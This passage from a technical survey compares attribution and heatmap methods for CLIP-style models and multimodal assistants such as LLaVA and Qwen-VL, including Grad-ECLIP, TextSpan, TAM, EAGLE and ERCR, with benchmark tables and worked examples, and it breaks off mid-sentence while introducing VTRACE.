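Independent tests in *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose own method the next section covers, show that outlining an object differs from explaining a score. CLIP Surgery had the best mask overlap of the methods compared, with an IoU of 0.347, but its hottest point fell on the object in only 57.6% of images. On ImageNet, its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.070, compared with −0.074 for Grad-CAM. For finding COCO images from captions, the difference was −0.037, close to raw attention's −0.046. A negative value means that restoring the hottest pixels recovered less performance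 than remained after removing them. Zhao and colleagues point out that CLIP Surgery gives almost the same heat to the whole object, so it does not rank the most important pixels first.

Liu and colleagues also measured what the class token takes from each patch in the last attention step, which is the patch's value multiplied by its attention weight in each head. The similarity of these contributions to the text peaked inside the object's box in 65.7% of cases, with a gap of 0.275, compared with 21.8% and 0.000 for the values without the attention weights. The information that reaches the score therefore comes largely from the object, even when the map from the patch tokens is inverted. The effect of the attention weights may also explain why Grad-CAM fails on CLIP, since averaging the gradients over patches nearly removes those weights from the heatmap.

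### When CLIP does rely on the background

Some background heat is correct. To find out how often, *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) removes image regions from CLIP's computation and measures the effect on its score. It groups the patch tokens into clusters of similar content, with seven clusters in the published examples. It then blocks attention to one cluster at a time, in every layer and head, and recomputes the image vector. The drop in similarity to the text is that cluster's importance. Suppose the similarity is 0.30 for the full image, 0.20 without the cat, 0.28 without the sofa and 0.28 without the wall. The drops are 0.10, 0.02 and 0.02, so the cat gets 71% of the heat.

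This method measures dependence directly, but it gives every patch in a cluster the same score. On ImageNet, its deletion score (lower is better) was 0.181, compared with 0.312 for CLIP Surgery and 0.342 for Grad-CAM.

Agarwal and colleagues then drew heatmaps for the classes that CLIP wrongly predicted. The segmentation model Grounded SAM outlined the foreground, including any other prominent objects. If the heat overlapped more with the foreground, they counted the error as foreground-driven, and otherwise as background-driven. For foreground-driven errors, they used the language model GPT-4o to check whether the predicted and true classes looked alike, as a chimpanzee and a siamang do. CounterAnimals, one of the test sets, contains animals in usual and unusual surroundings.

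| Images (ViT-B/16) | Background-driven errors | Confusions of similar classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 9.1% | 46.6% |
| CounterAnimals | 6.7% | 60.4% |
| Objects on 20 edited backgrounds | 15.6% | 43.7% |
| The same objects, made smaller | 33.9% | 23.7% |

On CounterAnimals, CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the share of errors driven by the background was almost the same, at 6.23% and 7.26%. Lower accuracy in unusual surroundings therefore does not by itself show that the model relied on the background.

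The 33,000 edited images show objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 backgrounds. Across 18 CLIP and SigLIP models, the background-driven share ranged from 14.0% to 36.0%, and from 28.4% to 50.7% when the objects were smaller. Part of the increase for smaller objects may come from the method, because a cluster of coarse patches around a small object easily includes some background.

The percentages also cover only errors, so they leave out cases where CLIP reaches the right answer through the background. It recognized a water ouzel, for example, mainly by the surrounding water. On edited pictures with railway tracks, its most frequent predictions included locomotives and bullet trains, regardless of the object in the foreground.

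## Attributing an image-text score to image patches

The information CLIP's class token takes from the patches can match the text best on the object, even when the patch tokens themselves match it best on the background. An explanation of the score should therefore trace the score through the class token.

### Grad-ECLIP

Grad-ECLIP, the method Zhao and colleagues developed, starts from the last layer's attention output for the class token, $o=\sum_j a_{0j}v_j$. The next step approximates this output's share of the score as a weighted sum of its channels. The best weights are those that match the score's own gradient:

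$$w_c=\frac{\partial s}{\partial o_c},\qquad \sum_c w_c o_c=\sum_j a_{0j}\,(w\cdot v_j)$$

Each term on the right is one patch's contribution, its attention weight times its support for the text, as in attention times gradient.

Grad-ECLIP then replaces the attention weight. CLIP's softmax concentrates nearly all the weight on a few patches, and in example images the heatmap looked just like raw attention. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the query-key matches $q_0\cdot k_j$ themselves, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

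$$H_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\lambda_j\,(w\cdot v_j)\big),\qquad \lambda_j=\frac{q_0\cdot k_j-\min_i q_0\cdot k_i}{\max_i q_0\cdot k_i-\min_i q_0\cdot k_i}$$

An example with four patches shows the effect. The match scores are already divided by $\sqrt d$.

| Patch | Match score | Softmax weight | Loose weight | Support | Contribution | Grad-ECLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.951 | 1 | 1 | 0.951 | 1 |
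| 2 | 5 | 0.047 | 0.625 | 2 | 0.095 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.000 | 0 | 3 | 0.001 | 0 |

The loose weights make patch 2 visible, but they also give it a higher value than patch 1, which contributed ten times as much. The heatmap values also no longer sum to the attention output's contribution to the score.

Grad-ECLIP also departs from CLIP's computation by running the attention layer with one head instead of 12 to draw the heatmap. With the original heads, the heatmaps also highlighted context around the named object, and different heads highlighted different regions. Zhao and colleagues prefer the single head because its heatmap concentrates on the object. But CLIP computes its score with 12 heads, so the context may belong in the explanation.

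### How well Grad-ECLIP's heatmaps do

The table gives results for CLIP's ViT-B/16. Deletion and insertion use the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with the true class as the text. Deletion removes 0.5% of the pixels at a time and insertion restores them, up to half the image, and both track accuracy. The other three columns use 12,419 images with outlined objects.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game | Energy share | IoU |
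|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 89.0% | 0.600 | 0.287 |
| Grad-ECLIP with $\lambda_j=1$ | 0.254 | 0.372 | 83.6% | 0.441 | 0.331 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 57.6% | 0.398 | 0.347 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.336 | 0.361 | 47.1% | 0.444 | 0.089 |
| Grad-CAM on tokens | 0.342 | 0.268 | 18.5% | 0.315 | 0.125 |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | 13.8% | 0.284 | 0.011 |

Grad-ECLIP is clearly ahead on deletion and in the pointing game, but its insertion score is not significantly different from CLIP Surgery's. Most of its advantage remains when every patch gets the same weight, so the advantage comes mainly from combining the patches' values with the gradient at the class token. The loose weights mostly remove heat from the background, which raises the energy share from 0.441 to 0.600.

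Grad-ECLIP's lead is smaller with full captions. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on COCO, measuring how often CLIP still matched images with their captions. When CLIP searched for the image, Grad-ECLIP's deletion score was 0.125 (lower is better), compared with 0.132 for MaskCLIP, which compares the last layer's values with the text. When CLIP searched for the caption, MaskCLIP did slightly better than Grad-ECLIP on deletion, and attention times gradient did slightly better on insertion.

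Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people to predict which of two captions CLIP would score higher. The participants were right 67.6% of the time without heatmaps and 80.0% with them. Everyone did the questions without heatmaps first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The reported p-value of 0.032 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The study did not compare Grad-ECLIP with other heatmap methods, so those might have helped as much.

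### Words, phrases and fine-tuning

The same formula works on CLIP's text encoder, with the end-of-text token in place of the class token and words in place of patches. It scores each word's importance in matching a particular image. Zhao and colleagues tested these scores by deleting the most important words from COCO captions one at a time and measuring accuracy in finding the right image, where lower is better. Average accuracy was 0.100 when this formula ranked the words, compared with 0.108 for attention times gradient and 0.122 for rollout. Words for concrete things usually scored higher than abstract words, even when the abstract words were more common.

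The image heatmap can explain the score for a single word. For "holding", it highlighted a person's hands. For "standing", it highlighted the person's legs and some sticks standing upright in the snow. For "toy", it highlighted all three toys in a picture, and adding a colour narrowed the highlight to the toy of that colour. For "white horse", in a picture without a white horse, it still highlighted the horses.

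Zhao and colleagues conclude that CLIP adds up the concepts in a phrase. On 60 images, they compared each phrase's heatmap with the sum of its words' heatmaps. The average cosine similarity was 0.975 when the adjective and noun both fitted the image and 0.948 when the adjective did not. Multiplying the word maps instead gave 0.787 and 0.581. However, the method makes this result likely, because for a given image the patch scores before the ReLU are linear in the normalized text vector. The maps therefore add up whenever the phrase's vector is close to a weighted sum of the words' vectors, so the finding at least partly reflects the text encoder rather than how CLIP processes the image.

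An earlier version of the paper also used the heatmaps to fine-tune CLIP. A parser extracts phrases such as "black car" from a caption, and Grad-ECLIP draws a heatmap for each one. Summing the patch features, weighted by the heatmap, gives one vector for the region. Fine-tuning pulls this vector toward the phrase's text vector and away from those of other phrases, while CLIP's usual loss still matches whole images with whole captions.

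Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned EVA-CLIP, a variant of CLIP, on three million captioned images and measured how accurately it named the objects inside marked boxes.

| Training of EVA-CLIP ViT-B/16 | Accuracy on boxes |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 41.4% |
| CLIP's usual loss only | 42.9% |
| Region loss with Grad-CAM heatmaps | 54.2% |
| Region loss with MaskCLIP heatmaps | 54.3% |
| Region loss with Grad-ECLIP heatmaps | 57.3% |

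Matching whole images with captions worked about as well as before. Training with regions clearly helps, but it is a weak test of the heatmaps, because Grad-CAM's maps did very badly in the tests above and training with them still gave more than three quarters of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

### Splitting the image vector into contributions

Grad-ECLIP looks only at the last layer. A method that covers all layers comes from Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. Because of the skip connections, the final class token is the sum of its starting value and everything that each attention step and MLP added to it. Each attention step's addition is itself a sum over heads and tokens. The direct contribution of patch $j$ through head $h$ of layer $\ell$ is

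$$c_j^{\ell h}=P\,a_{0j}^{\ell h}\,W_{VO}^{\ell h}\,z_{\ell-1,j}$$

where $W_{VO}^{\ell h}$ combines the head's value and output matrices and $P$ is the projection into the space that images and texts share. The formula leaves out layer normalization, which the full calculation handles by using the scaling factors from the actual run. Every contribution is a vector in the shared space, so the program can compare it with a text vector $t$ directly:

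$$E_j=t\cdot\sum_{\ell,h}c_j^{\ell h}$$

This gives the heatmap without gradients. The final step subtracts the average heatmap over all ImageNet classes to remove what the texts share, much as CLIP Surgery does.

The heatmap leaves out what the MLPs add to the class token, but this matters little. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced all of these additions with their averages over ImageNet, accuracy fell from 75.25% to 74.12% on an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 and from 70.22% to 67.04% on a ViT-B/16. Replacing what the attention layers before the last four add also had little effect, but replacing what the last four add reduced accuracy drastically.

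Bousselham and colleagues call the heatmap TextSpan, but the name originally referred to an algorithm that describes what each head does. From 3,498 sentences, the algorithm picks the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across many images. It then removes that direction and repeats the search. Some heads specialized in shapes, colours, counting or places. Gandelsman and colleagues tested these descriptions on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Replacing the contributions of the place-related heads with averages raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on its worst group of images from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads reached at most 57.7% in five attempts. This intervention is stronger evidence about the model than a plausible heatmap because it changes the model's predictions.

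On ImageNet-Segmentation, the patch heatmap reached an mIoU of 54.50, compared with the 40.26 that Bousselham and colleagues measured for the same method. The mean average precision was almost the same in both studies, so the gap probably comes from how each study turned the heatmap into a mask. LeGrad's lead in mIoU would shrink from 18 points to about 4 if the higher figure were used.

### What direct contributions leave out

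The decomposition counts only what each token passes directly to the class token. It omits indirect effects, in which one part of the network changes what a later part does. Suppose layer 5 copies information about a dog into the token for a patch of sky, and attention in layer 11 moves it from there to the class token. The decomposition attributes that information to the sky patch. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, so a patch gets no credit for increasing the class token's attention to another patch.

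The small effect of replacing the early layers must be read the same way, because Gandelsman and colleagues replaced only what those layers add directly to the output. The early layers still computed the patch tokens that the last four layers used, so the result does not mean that CLIP could work without the early layers. A follow-up by Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, covers one kind of indirect effect, the path from a single MLP neuron through later attention heads to the output.

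Grad-ECLIP's last-layer heatmap also doesn't account for mixing in earlier layers, and adding those layers makes the heatmap worse. In the COCO image search, its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.033 with the last layer alone, −0.044 with four layers and −0.183 with eight. This seems to conflict with the importance of the last four attention layers. One possible reason is that the loose weights run from 0 to 1 in every layer, even if the class token took little information from most patches in that layer.

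### When words attend to patches

ALBEF and BLIP can also compare an image and a text more thoroughly than CLIP does. Their text tokens attend to the image tokens through cross-attention, and a small classifier then computes a matching score from the text's class token. This score can serve as the target of a heatmap, but few parts of the network preserve the image's spatial layout.

For a text of 8 tokens and an image of 197, the attention weights in one cross-attention head form an 8 × 197 table, with one row per text token and one column per image token. Every later output in the block has rows only for text tokens. As Wall and colleagues explain, a heatmap over the image must therefore come from either the attention weights or the normalized image tokens that supply the keys and values. The image tokens give one heatmap for the whole text, while the attention weights can give one for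 each text token.

For word $j$, Grad-CAM treats the heads as channels. It averages the gradients of the matching score $y$ over the $N$ patches and adds up the weighted attention rows:

$$\alpha_{h,j}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^h_{ji}},\qquad L_{ji}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h\alpha_{h,j}A^h_{ji}\Big)$$

Wall and colleagues applied this to a BLIP model fine-tuned on COCO. For one image-text pair, they drew a map for every word at every cross-attention layer. The maps highlighted different regions for different words, and also for the same word at different layers. The middle layers usually gave the most localized maps. In later layers, the maps for ordinary words became diffuse or disappeared.

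The disappearance has the same cause as the blank Grad-CAM heatmap in ViT-B/16. The matching score depends only on the text's class token, and in BLIP's last block no self-attention follows the cross-attention. Image information that an ordinary word receives in that block therefore can't affect the score, so the gradient with respect to the word's cross-attention is zero. Wall and colleagues describe a workaround that takes the head weights from the class token's row and applies them to the word's attention row. The resulting map is no longer blank, but in the last layer it shows only where the word attended, because that attention doesn't affect the score.

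Wall and colleagues report that ALBEF's own method uses the third layer of the multimodal encoder and averages the maps over heads and words. For the similarity between the outputs of its separate image and text encoders, it uses the image encoder's last self-attention layer. Averaging over words is a problem when one word matters most. In "the man beside the red car", the map for "car" counts as much as the map for "man". IteRPrimE, which outlines the object a phrase describes, therefore gives the main word more weight.

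### What a word's heatmap means

If the map for "dog" highlights the dog, the word's attention to those patches contributes to a higher match score for this caption and image. This does not establish that the model understands the word. Each word's token exchanges information with the rest of the caption before it attends to the image, so the token for "frisbee" may also carry information about the dog. The attention weights also have to add up to one even for a word that doesn't match the image, and rescaling can turn a slight preference for some patches into a hot spot. A better test is to change the word and check whether the map changes.

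For models with two separate encoders, such as CLIP, there is another difficulty. Grad-ECLIP can explain the score for the word "dog" alone or for a whole caption, but it cannot show which patches the word "dog" matched within the caption. That requires a score for every pair of word and patch. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, derive such scores from CLIP's structure. Their method compares the image $a$ and caption $b$ with an uninformative reference for each, a black image $r_a$ and a text of padding tokens $r_b$:

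$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}$$

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j$$

Here $f$ is the similarity score. $J^a_{ki}$ is the rate at which number $k$ of the image vector changes with image feature $i$, averaged over 50 steps between the reference and the actual image. $J^b_{kj}$ is the same for the caption. The two averages can be computed separately because neither encoder uses the other's input, so the formula does not apply to cross-attention. Adding up the features within each token leaves one number per pair of patch and word. For example:

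| | Dog patch | Ball patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| "ball" | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The bottom row corresponds to an ordinary heatmap for the caption. The rows above it also show that each word's attribution to the other object is negative.

The first equation is exact apart from small numerical errors. The pairs add up to the score itself only if every similarity involving a reference is close to zero, which is doubtful for CLIP because of the features that match every text. But the subtraction may help, since it removes much of this shared match.

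### Testing pairs of words and patches

Moeller and colleagues computed the pairs from the second-to-last layer of each encoder. They tested whether the highest-scored patch for an object's name lay inside the object's bounding box, using about 3,500 COCO image-caption pairs in which the object appeared only once. The table gives results for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16. Interaction-CAM is a version of Grad-CAM for pairs, and InteractionLIME fits a simpler model to CLIP's scores on altered inputs. Deletion removes the highest-scored patches for the whole caption and tracks the similarity score.

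| Method | Hottest patch in box | Median energy share | Patch deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moeller and colleagues | 79.0% | 72.3% | 16.33 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6% | 38.6% | 21.04 |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9% | 27.9% | 20.25 |
| Similarity of final tokens | 21.4% | 18.1% | 23.97 |
| Random order | – | – | 20.47 |

Interaction-CAM finds many of the objects, but removing its highest-scored patches lowers the similarity no faster than removing random ones. InteractionLIME ranked words about as well as the new method on this model and better on another. The comparison does not include Grad-ECLIP.

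Some evidence supports the view that CLIP matches words to the objects they name. In images with two different objects, the score between a name and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the score between a name and the other object was negative in 65.6%. A mismatch therefore often lowers CLIP's score for the image-text pair, which a heatmap that sets negative values to zero cannot show.

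Moeller and colleagues also tested this more directly by replacing an object's name with a plausible wrong one. In a small set of hand-annotated COCO captions, the attribution to the object fell in 95.2% of cases. In captions generated from templates, it fell in only 74.1% of cases, although the overall similarity fell in 89.1%.

The match also depends on the object and the training data. In an OpenCLIP model, the average share of heat inside the box was 0.92 for sheep and 0.07 for snowboards. Fine-tuning on COCO with the ordinary loss raised the model's pointing accuracy from 63.3% to 83.2%, which suggests that much of the earlier weakness came from the model rather than the attribution method. Moeller and colleagues sorted the worst cases by hand and found that about half came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields. CLIP's training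 does little to teach it to tell such objects apart, since a caption that mentions one of them usually fits an image that contains them all.

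## Tracing a multimodal assistant's answer to image regions

A multimodal assistant such as LLaVA-1.5 writes text about an image, so there is no single score to explain. An image encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the image into patch tokens. A small network called a projector converts these into the format of the language model's text tokens, which stand for words or pieces of words. The language model processes the image, prompt and answer as one sequence. Text and patch tokens share the same self-attention layers, unlike in BLIP, where text tokens attend to the image through separate cross-attention layers.

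The model generates its answer one token at a time, appending each to its input before predicting the next. Every token can depend only on those before it, so a word late in the answer can depend on the image, the prompt or the answer so far. Sometimes the text alone makes the next word almost certain.

### A target score for each word

For an image $I$, a prompt $q$ and the tokens $y_{<t}$ already written, the target score of token $y_t$ is its log-probability. A whole answer of $n$ tokens has the sum of these scores:

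$$s_t=\log p(y_t\mid I,q,y_{<t}),\qquad \log p(y\mid I,q)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}s_t$$

Dividing the sum by $n$ makes long and short answers comparable. But the sum also includes words that needed no help from the image. To find the words that did, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, compare each token's score on the real image with its score on a fully blurred copy $\tilde I$:

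$$\mathrm{LLR}_t=\log p(y_t\mid I,q,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid \tilde I,q,y_{<t})$$

In one example, LLaVA-1.5 named Leonardo da Vinci as the painter of a picture. Blurring the image hardly changed the probabilities of "ardo", "da", "V" and "inci", because the model could already predict these tokens from the start of the name. Xing and colleagues explain only the tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold.

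Sometimes an entire answer barely depends on the image. MMVP is a set of 300 questions about images that CLIP fails to tell apart. Blurring the image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% in 25.3% of cases. The same happened in 16.3% of cases for LLaVA-OneVision and 3.3% for Cambrian, which combines several image encoders. The image has little influence on these answers for a heatmap to show, so Xing and colleagues dropped these cases before comparing methods.

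Perturbation tests also need care because an assistant may give a different answer when part of the image is removed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) reject such tests for this reason in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*. The other studies in this section keep the original answer and recompute the probability of its tokens on the altered image. This solves the problem, but the retained words still carry information from the original image. For example, "fork" remains likely after "a knife and a" even if the whole table has been removed.

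### Attention from answer words to image tokens

The simplest map uses attention. The model predicts each word from the last token before it, so the map is that token's attention row, averaged over the heads and restricted to the image tokens.

These maps have hot spots unrelated to the word, much like those in vision transformers. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that irrelevant image tokens at fixed locations received high attention whatever the word was. For "banana", some of the highest weights fell on patches without a banana. The paper traces this pattern to extremely large values in a few dimensions of the tokens' vectors.

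Text also draws attention away from the image. In *Look on Demand* (2026), attention scores before the softmax were about 2.5 times as high for text tokens as for image tokens, averaged over 35 layers. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then fell, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. A faint map for a late word may therefore mean that the model got its image information through earlier words rather than directly from the image.

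Strong attention to the image doesn't show that the model interpreted it correctly either. In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The model wrongly answered yes, with a probability of 0.58, and attention to the image was highest at the layer that produced the wrong word. Across a set of wrong answers, the layer with the most image attention predicted the right answer only 7.7% of the time. This percentage is somewhat misleading because the set contained only wrong final answers, so any layer that agreed with the final answer would score zero. But the result still rules out total attention to the image as a sign of a correct answer.

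### Token Activation Map

Token Activation Map, or TAM, comes from the group behind CLIP Surgery and uses no attention weights. The language model's last step multiplies a token's final vector by a weight vector $w$ for each word in the vocabulary, which gives that word's score. TAM applies the same step to the final vectors $F^v$ of the image tokens:

$$A_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(F^v w_{t_i})$$

where $t_i$ is the word to explain. This is a class activation map with the vocabulary as the list of classes. Li and colleagues note that Grad-CAM gives the same map, because the gradient at the vector that predicts the word is proportional to $w$.

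The raw map for one word often resembles those of earlier words. In a picture of a laid table, the map for "fork" also highlighted the plate, which the model had already mentioned. TAM removes the overlap in four steps:

1. Draw the raw map $A_k$ for every earlier word, in the prompt as well as the answer.
2. Average these maps into a context map $E$, giving more weight to words whose final vectors also score highly for the current word. Earlier copies of the same word get no weight.
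3. Find the factor $s$ that makes $sE$ fit $A_i$ best by least squares, subtract $sE$ from $A_i$, and set negative values to zero.
4. Smooth the result with a filter that sorts the nine values in each 3 × 3 window and gives most weight to those near the median.

Li and colleagues describe the overlap as interference from earlier words. In the usual order, however, the image comes before the question and the answer, so the image tokens' vectors cannot depend on either and would be the same if the model had never written "plate". The overlap more likely arises because related words have similar weight vectors, or because image tokens contain information about several objects. For the same reason, the raw map shows which image tokens match a word, not which ones led the model to write it.

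Li and colleagues tested TAM on captions of 5,000 COCO images. Object IoU compares a noun's thresholded map with the object's mask. Function-word IoU is the share of the image that stays below the threshold for words such as "the" and "and", which should produce no heat. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two. These are the results for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open assistant.

| Method | Object IoU | Function-word IoU | Combined |
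|---|---|---|---|
| TAM | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |
| Raw token map (CAM) | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| AttnLRP | 9.92 | 52.41 | 16.69 |
| Raw attention | 8.20 | 92.87 | 15.07 |
| Rollout | 5.74 | 96.50 | 10.83 |

Attention and rollout score well on function words only because their maps are nearly empty for every word. Subtracting the context map raises the function-word score from 51.93 to 69.03 but the object score only from 21.23 to 22.41. Most of the gain on objects comes from the filter. On seven assistants, TAM improved the combined score by 5.45 to 11.01 points. All these scores measure how well the maps match people's expectations, not whether the model used the highlighted region.

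### Searching for regions that matter

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, test the image directly. Their method, EAGLE, needs only the model's output probabilities. It divides the image into 64 regions of similar colour and scores a set of regions $S$ by two criteria:

$$F(S)=\sum_t p(y_t\mid S)+\sum_t\big(1-p(y_t\mid V\setminus S)\big)$$

Here $V$ is the set of all regions, and the prompt and earlier words stay fixed. The first sum is high if the regions in $S$ are sufficient for the chosen words, and the second is high if they are necessary. The sums can differ when a picture shows two dogs, because either dog may be sufficient for the word "dog" but neither is necessary.

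EAGLE starts with no regions, tries adding each one, keeps the best, and repeats with the remaining regions until it has ranked them all. With 64 regions, this takes 2,080 trials. The heatmap depends on how much $F$ changes at each step.

Chen and colleagues explained single object words in COCO captions. In the table, a hit means the hottest point of the heatmap lies in the object's bounding box. iGOS++, the method of Xing and colleagues, optimizes a mask over the image. LLaVA-CAM is related to Grad-CAM but adds smoothing.

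| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B: insertion | LLaVA-1.5 7B: deletion | LLaVA-1.5 7B: hits | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: insertion | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: deletion | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: hits | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE | 0.640 | 0.205 | 80.5% | 0.811 | 0.213 | 77.9% | 436 |
| iGOS++ | 0.409 | 0.381 | 66.2% | 0.482 | 0.348 | 67.3% | 53 |
| TAM | 0.386 | 0.416 | 18.2% | 0.577 | 0.317 | 53.7% | 5 |
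| LLaVA-CAM | 0.406 | 0.404 | 24.7% | 0.417 | 0.477 | 21.8% | 25 |

EAGLE's lead on insertion and deletion is partly due to its search, which maximizes almost the same quantities that those metrics measure. The hits are more independent evidence. TAM's poor result on LLaVA-1.5 is consistent with the point that a match between an image token and a word doesn't necessarily show what the model used. EAGLE's main drawback is that each explanation takes over seven minutes. Its lead also shrinks when it explains whole answers to MMVP questions, where the best insertion scores for LLaVA-1.5 were 0.796 for EAGLE and 0.776 for LLaVA-CAM. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the larger role of language and reasoning in such answers.

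To separate image evidence from language habit, EAGLE adds the ranked regions one by one and tracks each word's probability. With $\pi_{:r}$ as the first $r$ regions, the influence score is

$$I_t=\sum_r\Big(p(y_t\mid \pi_{:r})-\min_j p(y_t\mid\pi_{:j})\Big)$$

A word that depends only on the text has a flat curve and a score near zero. However, the minimum excludes the empty image and only covers the curve from the first region onward. If one region is enough to make a word certain, its curve is also flat, and the score wrongly suggests that the word came from language habit.

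Removing regions also creates pictures unlike those the model trained on. After EAGLE blocked part of a photograph, Qwen2.5-VL's answer included "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo". Scores depend on what replaces the removed regions. On MMVP, Xing and colleagues' method had an insertion score of 0.811 with its original blurred background, 0.696 with random noise and 0.644 with a blank background.

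### Evidence recomposition

*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) presents ERCR, a method that starts from the same raw token map as TAM. ERCR first deals with fragmented maps. An object that spans several image tokens may get a high score in one and low scores in its neighbours, depending on where the grid lines fall. ERCR therefore processes the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size, draws a map for the same word each time, aligns the maps with the original image and averages them.

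It then subtracts a context map, again scaled by least squares, but weights the earlier words in nearly the opposite way to TAM. For each earlier position, it compares the model's 50 most likely next tokens with those at the current position. The earlier word gets more weight when the two lists overlap less. Liang and colleagues reason that positions with similar predictions probably share real evidence, which the subtraction should preserve.

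The table compares the methods on COCO captions. The drop is how much the object word's log-probability falls when the 30% of the image with the highest heatmap values is removed and the rest of the answer is kept fixed.

| Model | Combined score: CAM | Combined score: TAM | Combined score: ERCR | Drop: CAM | Drop: TAM | Drop: ERCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.14 | 39.10 | 44.45 | 1.96 | 2.18 | 2.40 |
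| InternVL2.5-2B | 23.63 | 32.19 | 43.72 | 0.44 | 1.79 | 2.20 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 23.80 | 30.73 | 44.69 | 0.48 | 2.02 | 2.27 |
| InternVL3-2B | 21.97 | 34.05 | 43.86 | 0.68 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

A drop of 2.40 means that the word's probability falls to about 9% of its earlier value. These drops show that the highlighted regions affect the word, which removes some of the doubt about token maps. The raw map was nearly as good as TAM on Qwen2-VL but almost useless on the InternVL models.

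ERCR also had the highest combined score on all nine models and three datasets in the study, and it takes 1.93 seconds per sample, compared with 1.61 for TAM. On Qwen2-VL-2B, context subtraction raises the score more than averaging does. With the same filter throughout, the score is 31.57 with neither, 36.65 with averaging alone and 41.78 with subtraction alone.

The subtraction also removes good evidence. For object words, it removed 83% of the heat outside the object's mask and 58% of the heat inside it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the context map can contain useful evidence when two words refer to the same part of the image.

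### One predictable word, several maps

Suppose an assistant describes a table with "a plate, a knife and a fork", and all three are in the picture. The probability of "fork" is 0.90 with the image and 0.80 with a blurred copy, so its log-likelihood ratio is only 0.12. For "plate", the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.05, and the ratio is 2.48. The image therefore mattered a great deal for "plate" and very little for "fork". With four regions, the maps for "fork" might look like this:

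| Region | Attention | Raw token map | Context map | TAM after subtraction | EAGLE's first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 0.02 | 4 | 1 | 2.85 | 0.88 + 0.19 = 1.07 |
| Plate | 0.02 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.82 + 0.10 = 0.92 |
| Knife | 0.02 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.83 + 0.11 = 0.94 |
| Tablecloth | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90 |

The attention map is hottest on the tablecloth, where one token attracts attention from every word. TAM's least-squares factor is 23/20 = 1.15, and subtracting 1.15 times the context map leaves heat only on the fork. ERCR would probably give a similar but smoother map. If the knife lay across the fork, both methods might also subtract the fork's heat.

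EAGLE also ranks the fork first, but the fork matters little, since showing that region alone raises the word's probability only from 0.80 to 0.88. Rescaling the heatmap removes this information, so the map for "fork" can look as convincing as the one for "plate".

The influence score should make up for this, but here it separates the words poorly. If the probabilities for "fork" are 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90 as regions appear, its score is 0.05. If the probabilities for "plate" are 0.55, 0.58, 0.60 and 0.60, its score is 0.13. Measuring from the blurred image instead would give 0.37 for "fork" and 2.13 for "plate". With 64 small regions, one region rarely contains a whole plate, so the error is usually smaller. Publishing each word's log-likelihood ratio next to its heatmap would still be a simple safeguard.

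### Following evidence through written reasoning

Many assistants write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the image may then influence the answer mainly through that text. In the table example, the knife in the picture leads the model to write "knife", which makes "fork" likely. A map of direct contributions to "fork" does not show this indirect influence.

In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that such routes can carry most of the evidence. In one picture, an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct contribution, 51st by its strongest single path through the reasoning, and 2nd when all paths were counted. Image evidence also ranks too low when methods score image and text tokens together. After an assistant correctly counted two dogs, the ten tokens ranked highest by two existing methods included option letters and punctuation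 but no image patches.

VTRACE, the method Yuan and colleagues propose, starts by measuring what each token $i$ contributes directly to each later token $j$:

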